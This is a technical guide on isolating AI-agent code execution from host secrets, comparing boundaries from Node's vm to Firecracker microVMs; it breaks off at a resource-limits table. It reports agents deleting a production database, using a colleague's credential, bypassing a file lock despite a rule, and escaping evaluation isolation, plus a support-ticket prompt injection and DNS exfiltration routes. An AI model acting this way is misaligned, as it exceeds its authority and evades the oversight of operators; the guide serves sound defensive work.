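# Sandboxing the code an AI agent runs on a server, and testing that host secrets stay out of reach

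## What a code-execution tool does and what must be kept from it

An AI agent is a program that reads the text a language model produces, carries out the actions it describes and feeds the results back to the model until the task is done. Developers call each available action a tool, such as looking up an order, searching the web or sending an email. A code-execution tool is the most general kind. It runs code the model has written and returns the output. On a server, that code may run alongside API keys (the passwords one piece of software uses with another), database connections and other users' data. Sandboxing means running the code where it can't reach them.

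### From single tool calls to one program

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides an ordinary tool call into five steps. The application sends the model a request along with a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call. The application runs its own code on the input in that call, then sends the model a second request containing the output, and the model either gives its final answer or makes another call. Each call is a short structured message. According to Varda and Pai's *Code Mode*, the model emits a special marker, the tool's name and arguments, and a closing marker, and the software running the model then pauses it and passes the message on. If a tool needs a database connection, code that a developer wrote in advance opens it. The model only chooses which piece of that code to run and with what input.

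This works well for one or two lookups but badly for many. For example, a support agent might have to total the refunds paid to 20 customers, each with 50 order rows. With ordinary calls, the agent makes 20 lookups, and all 1,000 rows go into the model's context, the text it reads before each reply. The model then has to add up the figures by reading them. Many models can issue several calls in one reply, which saves some waiting, but the rows still go into the context.

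The alternative is to let the model write a program:

```
total = 0
for customer_id in customer_ids:
    for order in get_orders(customer_id):
        total += order["refunded"]
print(total)
```

Each time the program calls `get_orders`, the application does one lookup. The code runs the loop and does the addition, and the model reads only the final number. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a nearly identical job, checking the travel spending of 20 employees with 50 to 100 expense lines each. Anthropic estimates that putting 20 or more calls into one script avoids at least 19 passes through the model and cuts what the model reads from 200 KB to 1 KB.

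Developers choose this design for speed, cost and sometimes accuracy. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports an average improvement of 11% (meaning percentage points) on two web-search benchmarks, with 24% fewer input tokens, the word fragments that models read and vendors bill for. Anthropic was measuring its own product. On BrowseComp, a test of finding one well-hidden fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 33.3% to 46.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6%. On DeepsearchQA, where each question has many right answers, the two models gained 6.8 and 7.5 points. The price-weighted token count rose for Opus 4.6, so using fewer tokens did not always reduce the bill.

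The gain depends heavily on the job, so results for web search may not hold for totalling refunds. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* also reports internal tests in which billed input tokens fell by 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. It reports no gain and about 8% higher cost on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which each turn involves only one or two calls.

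Outside the AI laboratories, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared code with ordinary calls by running 14 models on 309 benchmark tasks at the accountancy firm PwC. Eleven did at least as well with code. The other three, all older OpenAI models, scored between 19.7 and 26.9 points lower with code because they wrote line breaks in a form that made any longer script fail. The test functions only recorded the calls and fetched no data, so the result shows that most current models can express the right calls in code, but it doesn't measure the savings. The experiment closest to the refund job tested many independent calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 began dropping ordinary calls somewhere between 70 and 72, but still listed all 100 when it wrote a program.

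*Programmatic Tool Calling*, OpenAI's documentation for its version of the feature, recommends ordinary tool calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval. Calculating the refund total only requires reading data, so it suits a program well.

### One request, traced through four parts

The agent's own server process is the easiest place to run the model's program but also the worst, because the program can then read whatever that process can read. In the refund example, the server holds the database password and the payments service key that the agent uses in other jobs to issue refunds. The program needs neither credential, since it only has to make 20 lookups and compute one sum.

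A safer design splits the work among four parts. The *host* is the trusted server process that runs the agent and holds its credentials. The *worker* is a separate thread, process, container or virtual machine where the model's code runs. The *message bridge* is the channel between the two. A *tool handler* is a function on the host that checks a request from the worker and carries it out.

To look up the seventh customer, the program calls `get_orders`. Inside the worker, this is only a *stub*, a function that looks like the tool but does nothing except send a request over the message bridge. The request contains the tool's name and a customer number. On the host, the tool handler checks that this number belongs to one of the 20 customers in the job, queries the database with the password and copies the 50 rows back over the bridge. The loop then moves on to the eighth customer. Once the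 program has printed its total, the host passes that one line to the model and discards the worker. The handler uses the password 20 times during the job without it ever leaving the host.

Commercial systems already work roughly like this. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, which Varda and Pai describe, a supervisor outside the sandbox holds the access tokens. Anthropic pauses the program at each tool call until the developer's application returns a result. Anthropic's worker, a container, has no internet access and can reach only the files in its own workspace, according to the company's *Code execution tool*.

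### Where harmful code comes from

The most ordinary source of harm is a mistake. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to a misread routine task and reports a 30-hour outage. A credential made the mistake so damaging. PocketOS had created a token for adding and removing web domains and, according to the account quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, did not know it could also delete storage volumes.

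An agent working on a user's task sometimes misjudges what the user has allowed and does more than anyone authorised, which researchers call overeagerness. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and found that the rate of overeager behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when they removed the statement of what was in scope. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.51% across a range of agents and models, in scenarios built to draw the behaviour out. Neither figure measures how often overeagerness occurs in everyday use.

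In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions, using a second model to simulate the user and the tool results. In one scenario, the agent's own credential stopped working while a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. Three recent models each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. These counts probably understate the tendency, because in some sessions the agent never came across the file.

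The second source is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them. Willison (2025) discusses a demonstration by the firm General Analysis that closely resembles the refund example. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the agent to read a table of secret tokens and paste the contents into the ticket. A developer later asks a coding assistant to list recent tickets. The assistant's database connection bypasses the usual per-row access rules, so the assistant can follow the planted instructions, and the attacker reads the tokens in the ticket. Supabase, whose database product featured in the demonstration, describes the attack in much the same way in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). Running the lookups in code gives some accidental protection, because the model never reads the 1,000 rows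 and so cannot follow a hostile note in one of them. But it still reads the ticket that started the job and anything the program prints.

The remaining source is a model that pursues a goal its operator did not set. There is now some evidence of this, though less than for the other sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents were running internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off. The agents got past their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI, with no outside attacker directing them. They were still pursuing their evaluation tasks, so it is debatable whether this was a goal the operator did not set or an extreme case of overeagerness, but the distinction matters little to whoever runs the server.

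### Four losses to prevent

"The secrets are safe" can mean several things, and a design that prevents one loss can leave another wide open.

| Loss | In the refund example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential | The program reads the payments key and prints it or sends it away | A worker that never contains the key |
| Misuse of a credential that stays hidden | The program never sees the payments key, but calls a refund tool 500 times and the host obeys | Checks in the tool handler, or leaving that tool out of the job |
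| Another user's data | The program looks up a customer outside the 20, or finds rows left over from an earlier job | Checks in the tool handler, and a fresh worker for each job |
| Control of the host | The program breaks out of the worker and runs with the host's own powers | The isolation boundary, meaning whatever mechanism separates worker from host |

Theft gets the most attention. A thief can use a copied key from anywhere, long after the job has ended, until somebody revokes it. Misuse stops when the worker stops, but it can do just as much damage before then. The agent deleted data with the PocketOS token without anyone stealing it, and a perfectly hidden token with the same powers would have allowed the same deletion if a tool handler had passed on the command. In the Supabase demonstration, one loss led to another when the agent misused an over-powerful database connection to hand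 over other credentials. Control of the host is the worst of the four because it brings the other three with it. Code that runs as the host can read both credentials, skip every check in the tool handlers and query any customer's data.

### Why the worker's code counts as hostile

Suppose the program the model writes for the refund job begins by listing every environment variable, the named settings that a process inherits and that often include passwords. The model may be repeating a debugging habit from its training data, following an instruction in the ticket, or looking for access it was never given. The host receives the same program text in each case and cannot reliably tell the cases apart, so the defence has to work for the worst of them.

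*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* turns this into a design rule. Its threat model makes no assumption about the model's behaviour and requires the interfaces around the model to withstand deliberate attack, as an operating system must cope with any request from a hostile process. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned model can run a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents that, and that an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing if the execution layer blocks the action. The surrounding software can also fail. Rashidi confirmed a flaw in Claude Code, since patched, that let a malicious code repository extract API keys before the user had agreed to trust the repository.

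Models are improving, and training and filters now stop many attacks. This makes harmful code less frequent but doesn't limit what the remaining cases can do. Lim and Neo locked a file that the agent needed to edit, and each of the three models they tested tried to get around the lock in at least 87 of 100 sessions. When they added a written rule against this to the project's instructions, two models stopped completely. The third, Kimi K3, still did it in 13 of 100 sessions, in one of them after acknowledging the rule as a hard constraint. A developer who relies on written instructions therefore has to check whether each new model follows them reliably.

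Treating the code as hostile takes engineering effort and sometimes makes the tool less useful. Both drawbacks are small for the refund job, because a legitimate program needs 20 lookups and a sum, which is exactly what the sandbox allows. They are larger for a coding agent that has to install packages and read documentation online, since hostile code could use the same network access to send a secret out.

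## Choosing the boundary between worker and host

A developer who runs the refund program in a worker still has to choose how separate the worker is from the host. The worker could run inside the host's own process, in something close to a separate computer, or in one of several arrangements in between. These options differ in what the worker shares with the host, which can include memory, environment variables, files, the user account that determines what a program may open, and the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every request to read a file or use the network. A single flaw in the boundary can expose whatever the worker and host share.

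### Restricted contexts in the host's own process

The simplest option runs the model's program inside the host process and hides the dangerous parts of the language from it. Node.js, the software that most JavaScript servers run on, has a module called vm that gives code its own set of global variables, so the program can't reach the host's just by naming them. But the module's documentation, *VM (executing JavaScript)*, warns that vm "is not a security mechanism" and tells developers not to run untrusted code with it.

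The weakness is that a program given one host object may be able to reach others. Suppose the host gives the refund program one harmless thing, the host's function for writing to the log. In JavaScript, a function has links to whatever made it, and an object has links to the template it inherits from. The program may be able to follow those links from one host object to the next until it reaches one that can open files or start other programs. The developer has to block every such route, including any that the next version of Node.js adds, because an attacker needs only one.

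vm2, a popular open-source library built on the vm module, tries to block all these ways out of the sandbox. It places a stand-in, called a proxy, in front of each object that crosses between program and host, and the proxy checks every use. The maintainers say in the README that an airtight sandbox of this kind is extremely difficult to build in JavaScript and that people will probably find new ways out. They strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources.

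The library's recent record supports that advice. Its maintainer, Patrik Simek, announced the end of the project in July 2023 after yet another escape and revived it in late 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). Another critical escape followed in January 2026. In May, The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) listed twelve more, with severity scores from 9.1 to 10 out of 10. One of them bypassed the fix for a 2023 flaw.

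Later, researchers at GitLab used AI tools to find a flaw that also scored 10. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* traces the flaw to a configuration in the first example in vm2's README. Simek's fix blocks the attack GitLab reported, but developers who keep overly broad settings remain exposed.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists 45 security notices for 2026. Some concern crashes or time limits, and many of the flaws can be exploited only when an optional setting is on. One such setting lets sandboxed code use Node's https module, which could expose credentials in the host's web requests. The list is long partly because people are now searching harder for flaws, but attackers can use the same AI tools as the people reporting them. vm2 is therefore still unsuitable for running code written by a language model on a server that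 holds secrets, even though it is actively maintained.

Filtered Python has the same weakness. A filter might reject any program containing certain words, or remove built-in functions such as the one that opens files. Python's developers disabled the language's restricted mode in 2003 because they could not readily fix its holes. Ten years later Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, gave up on his pysandbox project after three years and concluded that the sandbox should go around Python, not inside it. Developers of the workflow tool n8n have since had similar problems.

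Filters on shell commands do no better. Rashidi describes a study in which a language model proposed ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub, and the proposed bypasses were tested in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. A filter can still catch honest mistakes with little overhead, but it shouldn't be the isolation boundary.

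### Threads, isolates and WebAssembly

A thread is a separate line of execution within a process. Running the program in its own thread lets the host keep working and stop the program if it loops forever, but does little to keep the host's secrets from it. By default, a Node.js worker thread gets a copy of the host's environment variables and can use the usual modules for files, networking and starting other programs. Python threads share the host's objects.

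A worker thread shares the host's process, so a memory bug anywhere in that process is also a danger. Akamai's *Inside Node2Shell* describes a flaw in Node.js's decompression code that lets someone who supplies malformed data crash the process, read its memory or run code in it. If the worker thread has the usual modules, the model's program could supply that data itself, and the memory at risk would include the database password.

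A bare V8 isolate has the JavaScript language but no functions for opening files or connections until the developer adds some. V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript in both Chrome and Node.js, and an isolate is a separate instance of it with its own memory for objects. Node.js worker threads also use isolates, but Node.js adds its modules to them.

For servers that run Node.js, the isolated-vm library offers this kind of boundary. According to *vm2 vs isolated vm*, a page on vm2's wiki, vm2 shares functions and data buffers with the host, while isolated-vm copies simple values across and requires an explicit reference for any function. This removes most of the references that lead from one object to another. Isolation then depends heavily on the copying code, where researchers at the security company Endor Labs found a critical flaw that could let a program corrupt the host's memory and possibly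 escape.

Isolates run only JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that many languages can compile to. To run Python, a developer can use an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, the best known being Pyodide. The interpreter and the model's program running inside it can read and write only one block of memory and call only the functions that the surrounding software supplies.

Those supplied functions can expose the host's files. Pyodide normally gives Python code access to the surrounding JavaScript environment. If that environment is a full Node.js process with file access, the Python program may reach the files through it without breaking WebAssembly. The other drawback is compatibility, since a package with parts in C or another compiled language needs a special build. The refund program only loops and adds, so it would run without trouble.

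### The dispute over isolates

Cloudflare runs its customers' code in isolates and makes the strongest commercial case for them. Varda and Pai report that an isolate starts in "a handful of milliseconds" and needs a few megabytes of memory. The host can therefore create a new isolate for each program and discard it afterwards, without managing a pool of waiting workers. These are Cloudflare's figures for a product it sells, but nobody seriously disputes that isolates are lightweight.

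Critics object that many isolates usually share one process. A bug that lets code write outside its own isolate can expose every other isolate in that process, along with anything the host keeps there. V8 is large and complicated, and attackers study it closely because it also runs in Chrome. Google regularly patches V8 bugs that attackers are already using.

The second objection applies even when V8 has no bug. Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers published in 2018, exploits this to make the processor access memory the program isn't allowed to read, then infers the contents from tiny timing differences. Titzer and Sevcik (2019), writing for the V8 team in *A year with Spectre*, concluded that software fixes were neither efficient nor complete and that the only effective remedy was to move sensitive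 data out of the process. Chrome now runs different websites in separate processes.

Cloudflare's reply is that it doesn't rely on the isolate alone. In *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020), Varda describes several added measures:

- The clock a program can read stands still while the program computes and moves only when it sends or receives data. Programs also can't start extra threads, which an attacker could use to build a clock.
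- The process that holds the isolates has no direct access to the file system or network.
- Customers with different levels of trust run in different processes, and a program that behaves suspiciously gets a process to itself.
- Cloudflare installs V8 security patches within about a day of their release.

In *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), Schwarzl and colleagues, including Varda, tested the remaining danger by mounting a Spectre attack on Cloudflare's system. They used a remote server as the clock and read secrets at 120 bits per hour, so copying a 256-bit key would take a little over two hours. Their defence moves suspicious programs to separate processes, and it wrongly flagged only 0.61% of programs.

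That result favours isolates for short jobs. A refund program that runs for a few seconds without network access has little time to leak anything this way, although a faster attack would weaken this argument. The result doesn't support running isolated-vm inside the agent's own server process, because the library doesn't include Cloudflare's added measures and the database password would be in the same memory. Isolated-vm is also in maintenance mode, according to vm2's README. A developer can avoid most of the problem by running the isolate in a separate process that holds no secrets.

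### Processes and containers

A child process is a program that the host starts and the operating system runs in its own memory. The model's code can no longer reach the host's objects, and a V8 bug exposes only the child. Starting the process takes little time. *My VM is Lighter (and Safer) than your Container* (Manco et al., 2017) reports a launch time of about 1 ms for a bare Linux process, and loading Python or Node.js adds to that.

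A worker with separate memory can still reach the host's secrets in other ways. By default, it inherits the host's environment variables and runs under the same user account, so it can open any file the host can, including configuration files that contain passwords. Clearing the worker's own variables isn't enough, because on Linux a program can often read the variables that another program under the same account started with. Giving the worker a different user account with almost no permissions blocks access to both those files and the host process's variables.

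A container goes further by giving a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. It runs almost any language and lets the model install packages, so coding tools often use one. Manco and colleagues found that Docker, the most widely used container software, took about a hundred times as long to start as their own virtual machine, which started in 2.3 ms, so a container takes a few hundred milliseconds.

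However, the host and every container on the machine share the same kernel, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains in its guidance. Linux accepts more than 300 kinds of request from programs, and Docker blocks only about 44 of them by default. A bug in how the kernel handles any of the others could give a hostile program control of the whole machine.

The software that sets up the container can also fail. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other systems. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files. Careless configuration is another risk. Rashidi also notes a benchmark in which capable models found and used known container weaknesses.

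In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that agents might find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape from a sandbox. For higher-risk uses, it recommends robust sandboxes with access only to what the task needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC ranks four levels of isolation, from none, where the agent runs alongside other work, to dedicated hardware.

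NVIDIA advises people who run coding agents to use virtualization so that the sandbox has a different kernel from the host. A container alone is a weak boundary for hostile code when the same machine holds secrets worth stealing, but it is much more reasonable on a machine that holds nothing else.

### Adding a second kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, is one of two common ways to keep the worker from calling the host's kernel directly. It keeps the container but adds a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When the model's code tries to open a file, gVisor handles the request, making only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. To reach the host, an attacker would usually have to break gVisor and then find a second flaw behind it.

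OpenAI used this design in 2021 to run large amounts of Python written by Codex, an early code-writing model that shares its name with the company's later coding agent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) explains that the team chose gVisor because a malicious program in an ordinary container could compromise the host. The team also added firewall rules that blocked all connections except those needed to control the experiment.

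The extra layer slows some work down. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) reports that simple requests to the kernel took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took 216 times as long. Google has since reworked how gVisor handles files, so the second figure is probably out of date, but jobs that open thousands of small files still slow down the most. Totalling refunds would hardly slow down, because the job spends nearly all its time waiting for the host.

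The other way is a virtual machine, which has its own complete kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, uses processor features to keep them apart. According to lecture notes from Rutgers University, this isolation extends through the operating system, which a container's doesn't. If the refund program takes over its kernel, it controls only a nearly empty virtual computer and still has to break the hypervisor to reach the host.

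Ordinary virtual machines can take many seconds to start. A microVM starts faster and has less to attack because it leaves out most of the emulated hardware, such as graphics and USB. Amazon built Firecracker, the best-known example, for its Lambda service, which runs customers' code on demand. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reports that a microVM starts running the customer's code in under 125 ms, with less than 5 MB of memory overhead. The 5 MB excludes the memory that the guest kernel and the program use, which is usually far more.

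MicroVMs on one machine still share a processor, so timing attacks remain possible. Firecracker's documentation recommends turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs use one processor core at the same time. Firecracker also needs hardware virtualization, which many rented cloud servers don't offer, whereas gVisor can run without it.

### The options compared

The figures below come from different years and machines, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Rashidi notes that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark, so the order of the rows reflects how each boundary works, not measured escape rates.

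| Boundary | Still shared with the host | What one flaw exposes | Start-up time and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted context (vm, vm2, filtered Python) | Process memory, environment, files, user account, kernel | Everything the host can read or do | Very little, as no new process starts |
| Thread | Process memory, files, user account, kernel; a copy of the environment by default in Node.js | Everything the host can read or do, often without any flaw | vm2 rates threads and processes together as "medium" |
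| V8 isolate | The process it runs in, user account, kernel | That process, including other isolates in it | A handful of milliseconds and a few megabytes (Varda and Pai) |
| Interpreter in WebAssembly | The process it runs in, user account, kernel, any functions supplied to it | That process, or whatever a careless function reaches | More than a bare isolate, because a whole interpreter has to load |
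| Child process | Files, user account, kernel; environment unless cleared | All the account's files without any flaw; the machine after a kernel flaw | About 1 ms plus loading the language (Manco and colleagues); memory depends on the language |
| Container | Kernel, any shared folders | The machine and its other containers | A few hundred milliseconds (Manco and colleagues); memory depends on the program |
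| Container with gVisor | The host's kernel, through a narrow set of requests | Usually only gVisor's own process; the machine after a second flaw | Container start-up plus gVisor; kernel requests 2.2 times slower (Young and colleagues) |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Processor and hypervisor | The virtual machine after a flaw in its kernel; the physical machine after a hypervisor flaw | Under 125 ms and under 5 MB, plus the guest's own memory (Agache and colleagues) |

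Speed, shown in the last column, matters little to most agents, because a model usually takes seconds to write a program and another 125 ms is hard to notice. Speed does matter to a company like Cloudflare, which runs huge numbers of very short jobs, and to anyone who keeps thousands of workers in memory at once.

### A rule for choosing

The minimum boundary should depend on what the host holds. If the host process holds credentials or other users' data, the model's code needs to run in a different process, under a different user account. This rule applies to nearly every server agent. It excludes vm, vm2, filtered Python, threads, and isolates or WebAssembly interpreters that run inside the host. If the host holds something as damaging to leak as a payments key, the worker should also have its own kernel or run on another machine.

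Tenancy, meaning whose code and data share a machine, can raise that minimum. When one company runs its own agent on a dedicated machine, a well-configured container may be enough, because there is little to steal if code escapes. When programs for different customers run side by side, each customer should have a separate microVM, or at least a container with gVisor. Isolates are also defensible here if someone maintains protections like Cloudflare's, which most developers would need to buy as a service.

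The languages the agent needs then narrow the choice. An isolate suits short JavaScript programs, and an interpreter in WebAssembly suits Python that needs few packages. An agent that installs software or runs shell commands needs a container or a virtual machine. If the code is hostile, it needs gVisor or a microVM.

An organisation can reasonably choose different boundaries for different products. Anthropic, for example, uses a different containment design for each of its three main agent products because they serve different audiences.

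For the refund agent, the host has both a payments key and many customers' records, and the model writes Python. A microVM is the safest fit, and its start-up time is trivial compared with the time 20 database lookups take. gVisor is the sensible alternative where the cloud provider doesn't allow virtualization. If the developer has the model write JavaScript instead, a hosted isolate would do the same job with less memory and maintenance.

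## Starting the worker with an empty environment

A strong boundary doesn't protect a secret that the worker already has when it starts. If a developer runs the refund program in a microVM but copies the server's settings into it, the program can print the payments key without escaping the microVM. So the worker needs an *empty environment*, a starting state with no inherited variables, credentials, files, open connections or network access.

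To set up a worker with an empty environment, the developer lists everything a new worker receives by default, removes all of it, adds back by name the items the job needs, and checks the result from inside the worker. Removing everything is safer than deleting known secrets, because a list of secrets goes out of date as soon as someone adds a new one to the server.

### Environment variables in a Node.js thread

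A Node.js worker thread gets a copy of the host's environment variables by default. Changing the copy doesn't affect the host, but the program running in the thread can still read every password in it.

The `env` option replaces the copy:

```
new Worker("./run-program.js", { env: {} })
```

Node.js programs read environment variables through `process.env`, which starts empty in this thread. To set a time zone, a developer writes `{ TZ: "UTC" }` instead of `{}`, and the thread gets only that variable.

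The special value `SHARE_ENV` makes the host and the thread read and write the same set of environment variables, as Node.js' *Worker threads* explains. The model's program could then read the payments key, or change a variable that the host uses later, such as the address of the payments service. `SHARE_ENV` is only suitable for code the developer trusts as much as the host's own code.

Secrets can also get into the thread even when `env` is empty. A new thread inherits the host's command-line options, including any script that Node.js loads before the main program. Many servers use such a script to read passwords from a settings file into environment variables. The script runs again in the new thread and puts the passwords back. Setting another option, `execArgv`, to an empty list prevents this. The host may also have stored values with `setEnvironmentData`. Node.js keeps these values separate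 from environment variables and copies them into every new thread, whatever `env` contains.

Even after a developer deals with all of this, the worker isn't empty, because its thread is part of the host process. On Linux, code in the thread can read a file containing the environment variables the host process started with. With the usual Node.js modules still available, the code can also open the server's settings file or load its configuration code from disk. The developer can't give the thread a different user account or working directory, since both belong to the whole process.

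Emptying a thread's environment variables is still worthwhile for trusted code that might print its settings during debugging, but it won't stop code written to find secrets.

### A child process with its own account

A child process gives the developer more control, but the defaults are just as generous. Along with the host's variables, a new process inherits its working directory, according to Node.js' *Child process*. A stricter way to start the refund program looks like this:

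```
spawn("/usr/bin/python3", ["/job/program.py"], {
  env: { LANG: "C.UTF-8" },
  cwd: "/job",
  uid: 5001,
  gid: 5001,
  stdio: ["ignore", "pipe", "pipe"]
})
```

The `env` line replaces the host's environment variables with a single one that sets how Python encodes text. The `cwd` line sets the working directory. The `uid` and `gid` lines switch the program to its own restricted user account and group. The last line gives the program no input and sends its output and error messages to the host. The command uses the full path to Python because the new environment has no `PATH`, the variable that lists where to look for programs. Without `PATH`, Node.js searches only two standard directories on Linux and may find a different version of Python or none.

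On Linux, a process normally needs administrator powers to start another one under a different account. A server that accepts requests from the internet shouldn't have those powers, so in practice the container software or a small separate launcher switches accounts.

The function used to start the process also matters. Node.js's `fork()`, which starts another Node.js program, passes on the host's command-line options and connects the child directly to the host's input and output unless the developer changes this. The operating system's own fork operation is a more serious problem. It copies the host's entire memory, including every password the host has loaded, so giving the child an empty list of environment variables doesn't keep those passwords out of its reach. Node.js's `fork()` doesn't copy the host's memory, but Python's `multiprocessing` module did so by default on Linux until version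 3.14.

### Open connections, files and start-up data

When a program opens a file or a network connection, the operating system gives the program a number called a file descriptor. A process that inherits the descriptor of a database connection can send queries without the password, because the host has already logged in. A thread shares all the host's descriptors. Node.js gives a process started with `spawn()` only the three standard channels, for input, output and errors, unless the developer lists more. A database library written in C may still open a connection that child processes can inherit, so counting the open descriptors from inside the worker is a useful check.

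Files are harder to remove because they reach a worker in so many ways:

- **Mounted directories.** A developer can mount a host directory, which makes it appear inside a container. Mounting the project directory is convenient, but it often contains the settings file with the passwords. Mounting the socket that controls the container software is worse, since a program that can use it can usually take over the machine.
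- **Configuration files.** Command-line tools for cloud services store credentials in the user's home directory. Clearing the variable that holds the directory's location doesn't hide these files, because a program can look up the location from the account name.
- **The container image.** This is the set of files from which a container starts. A key that someone copied into the image while building it is in every worker made from that image.
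- **Files added by the platform.** Kubernetes, the most widely used system for managing containers, places a credential for its own control interface in each container by default. The developer has to turn this off.
- **The working directory.** If the worker starts in the host's directory, a program that opens a file by its short name can get the server's copy. Python may also load modules from there.

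The simplest remedy is to mount nothing from the host. The worker gets a read-only image containing the language and its packages, plus an empty scratch directory that is deleted along with the worker.

A Node.js thread loads its own copy of each JavaScript module, but it can load any package installed for the host, including the one that connects to the database. A worker built from a separate image has only the packages the developer installed in that image. The refund program needs only Python's standard library.

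The host also has to give the worker some data to start with. For the refund job, this means the program text and the 20 customer numbers. Passing the whole job record might also give the worker the customer's email address or a login token, which the program doesn't need.

Node.js threads can also receive data that the host didn't mean to send. A buffer is a block of raw bytes, and Node.js often stores several small buffers in one shared pool of memory. If the host includes one of these buffers in a thread's start-up data, Node.js copies the entire pool into the thread, which the Node.js documentation describes as a possible security concern. The pool could contain part of a password that the host recently handled. The host can avoid this by passing only text and numbers.

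### Denying the network, including DNS

Network access lets the program send data out, and it can also give the program access to secrets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run a metadata service for the virtual machines they rent out. A program on one of these machines can request details about the machine from a special local address, and the response can include temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. The request needs no password because the service is designed to trust any program on the machine. A firewall rule that blocks only the public internet may leave this address open.

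Amazon's newer version makes a program request a token before it can ask for credentials. This defeats some attacks in which an outsider tricks a server into fetching a URL, but code running on the machine can make both requests itself. The developer therefore has to block the worker from reaching the address that provides credentials. The developer can also give the machine's cloud role no permissions, so that any credentials the worker does obtain grant no access.

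DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses, needs blocking too. If the firewall stops all web requests but still allows name lookups, a program can put a secret in the first part of a name under a domain the attacker owns, then look the name up. The attacker's server receives the lookup through ordinary DNS servers and records it, and one lookup can hold a 256-bit key.

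A worker with no network connection has none of these problems. Container software can start a container without a network connection, and a microVM has no network card unless the developer adds one. Web requests, DNS lookups and metadata requests then all fail, so nobody has to maintain a list of blocked addresses. The host and worker can still exchange messages over a pipe or a direct channel provided by the hypervisor.

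This is too strict for an agent that has to install packages or read web pages. Such an agent can send its traffic through a proxy, a program outside the worker that allows connections only to certain destinations. The proxy should also do the name lookups so the worker doesn't need DNS.

### Cloudflare's Worker Loader

Cloudflare lets a developer make most of these choices in one place. Its Worker Loader creates an isolate for a piece of code while the application is running. Cloudflare calls the isolate a Dynamic Worker and the application that creates it the parent. If the model wrote the refund program in JavaScript, the parent could start it like this:

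```
env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-10-01",
  mainModule: "program.js",
  modules: { "program.js": programText },
  env: { ORDERS: ordersStub },
  globalOutbound: null,
  limits: { cpuMs: 500, subRequests: 50 }
})
```

The new worker's `env` object contains only what the parent puts in it. Here that is `ORDERS`, a stub that sends order lookups back to the parent. The parent can also include plain data such as text and numbers. Secrets in the parent's own `env` are often plain text, so a developer has to avoid copying that whole object into the worker's.

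The network setting has a less safe default. According to Cloudflare's *API reference*, a worker whose developer leaves out `globalOutbound` inherits the parent's network access, which usually covers the entire public internet. Setting it to `null` makes `fetch()` and `connect()`, the two functions for opening connections, fail. Cloudflare's *Codemode* describes a ready-made tool for running code from language models that uses `null` by default, so a developer who moves from that tool to the plain Worker Loader and forgets the setting opens the network without any warning. Cloudflare describes the block in terms of those two functions, so name lookups are worth testing separately.

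The developer can also set `globalOutbound` to a gateway, which is code in the parent that receives every outgoing request. The gateway can refuse a request, record it or add a credential that the worker never receives. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes how the company extended this arrangement to its containers, with lists of allowed and denied destinations.

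Developers who copy the example gateway in Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* should know that it adds a token to requests for one address but forwards requests to every other address too. The program can't see the token, but it could still send customers' orders anywhere on the internet. A gateway for hostile code has to reject every destination that isn't on a list of allowed addresses.

Cloudflare considers it most secure to block the network completely and supply specific functions such as `ORDERS`. Varda and Pai add that filtering web traffic is hard because the supervisor may not know which requests an API needs, and the model may not be able to predict which ones will fail. A gateway is useful mainly when the program depends on an existing library that makes its own web requests.

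### Limits on time, memory, processes and output

A worker with an empty environment can still use up the machine's resources. The model might write a loop that never ends, or a hostile program might start thousands of copies of itself. Something outside the worker has to enforce resource limits, because code inside the worker can change or ignore any limit set there.

| Limit | Worker thread | Child process | Container or microVM |
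|---|---|---|---|
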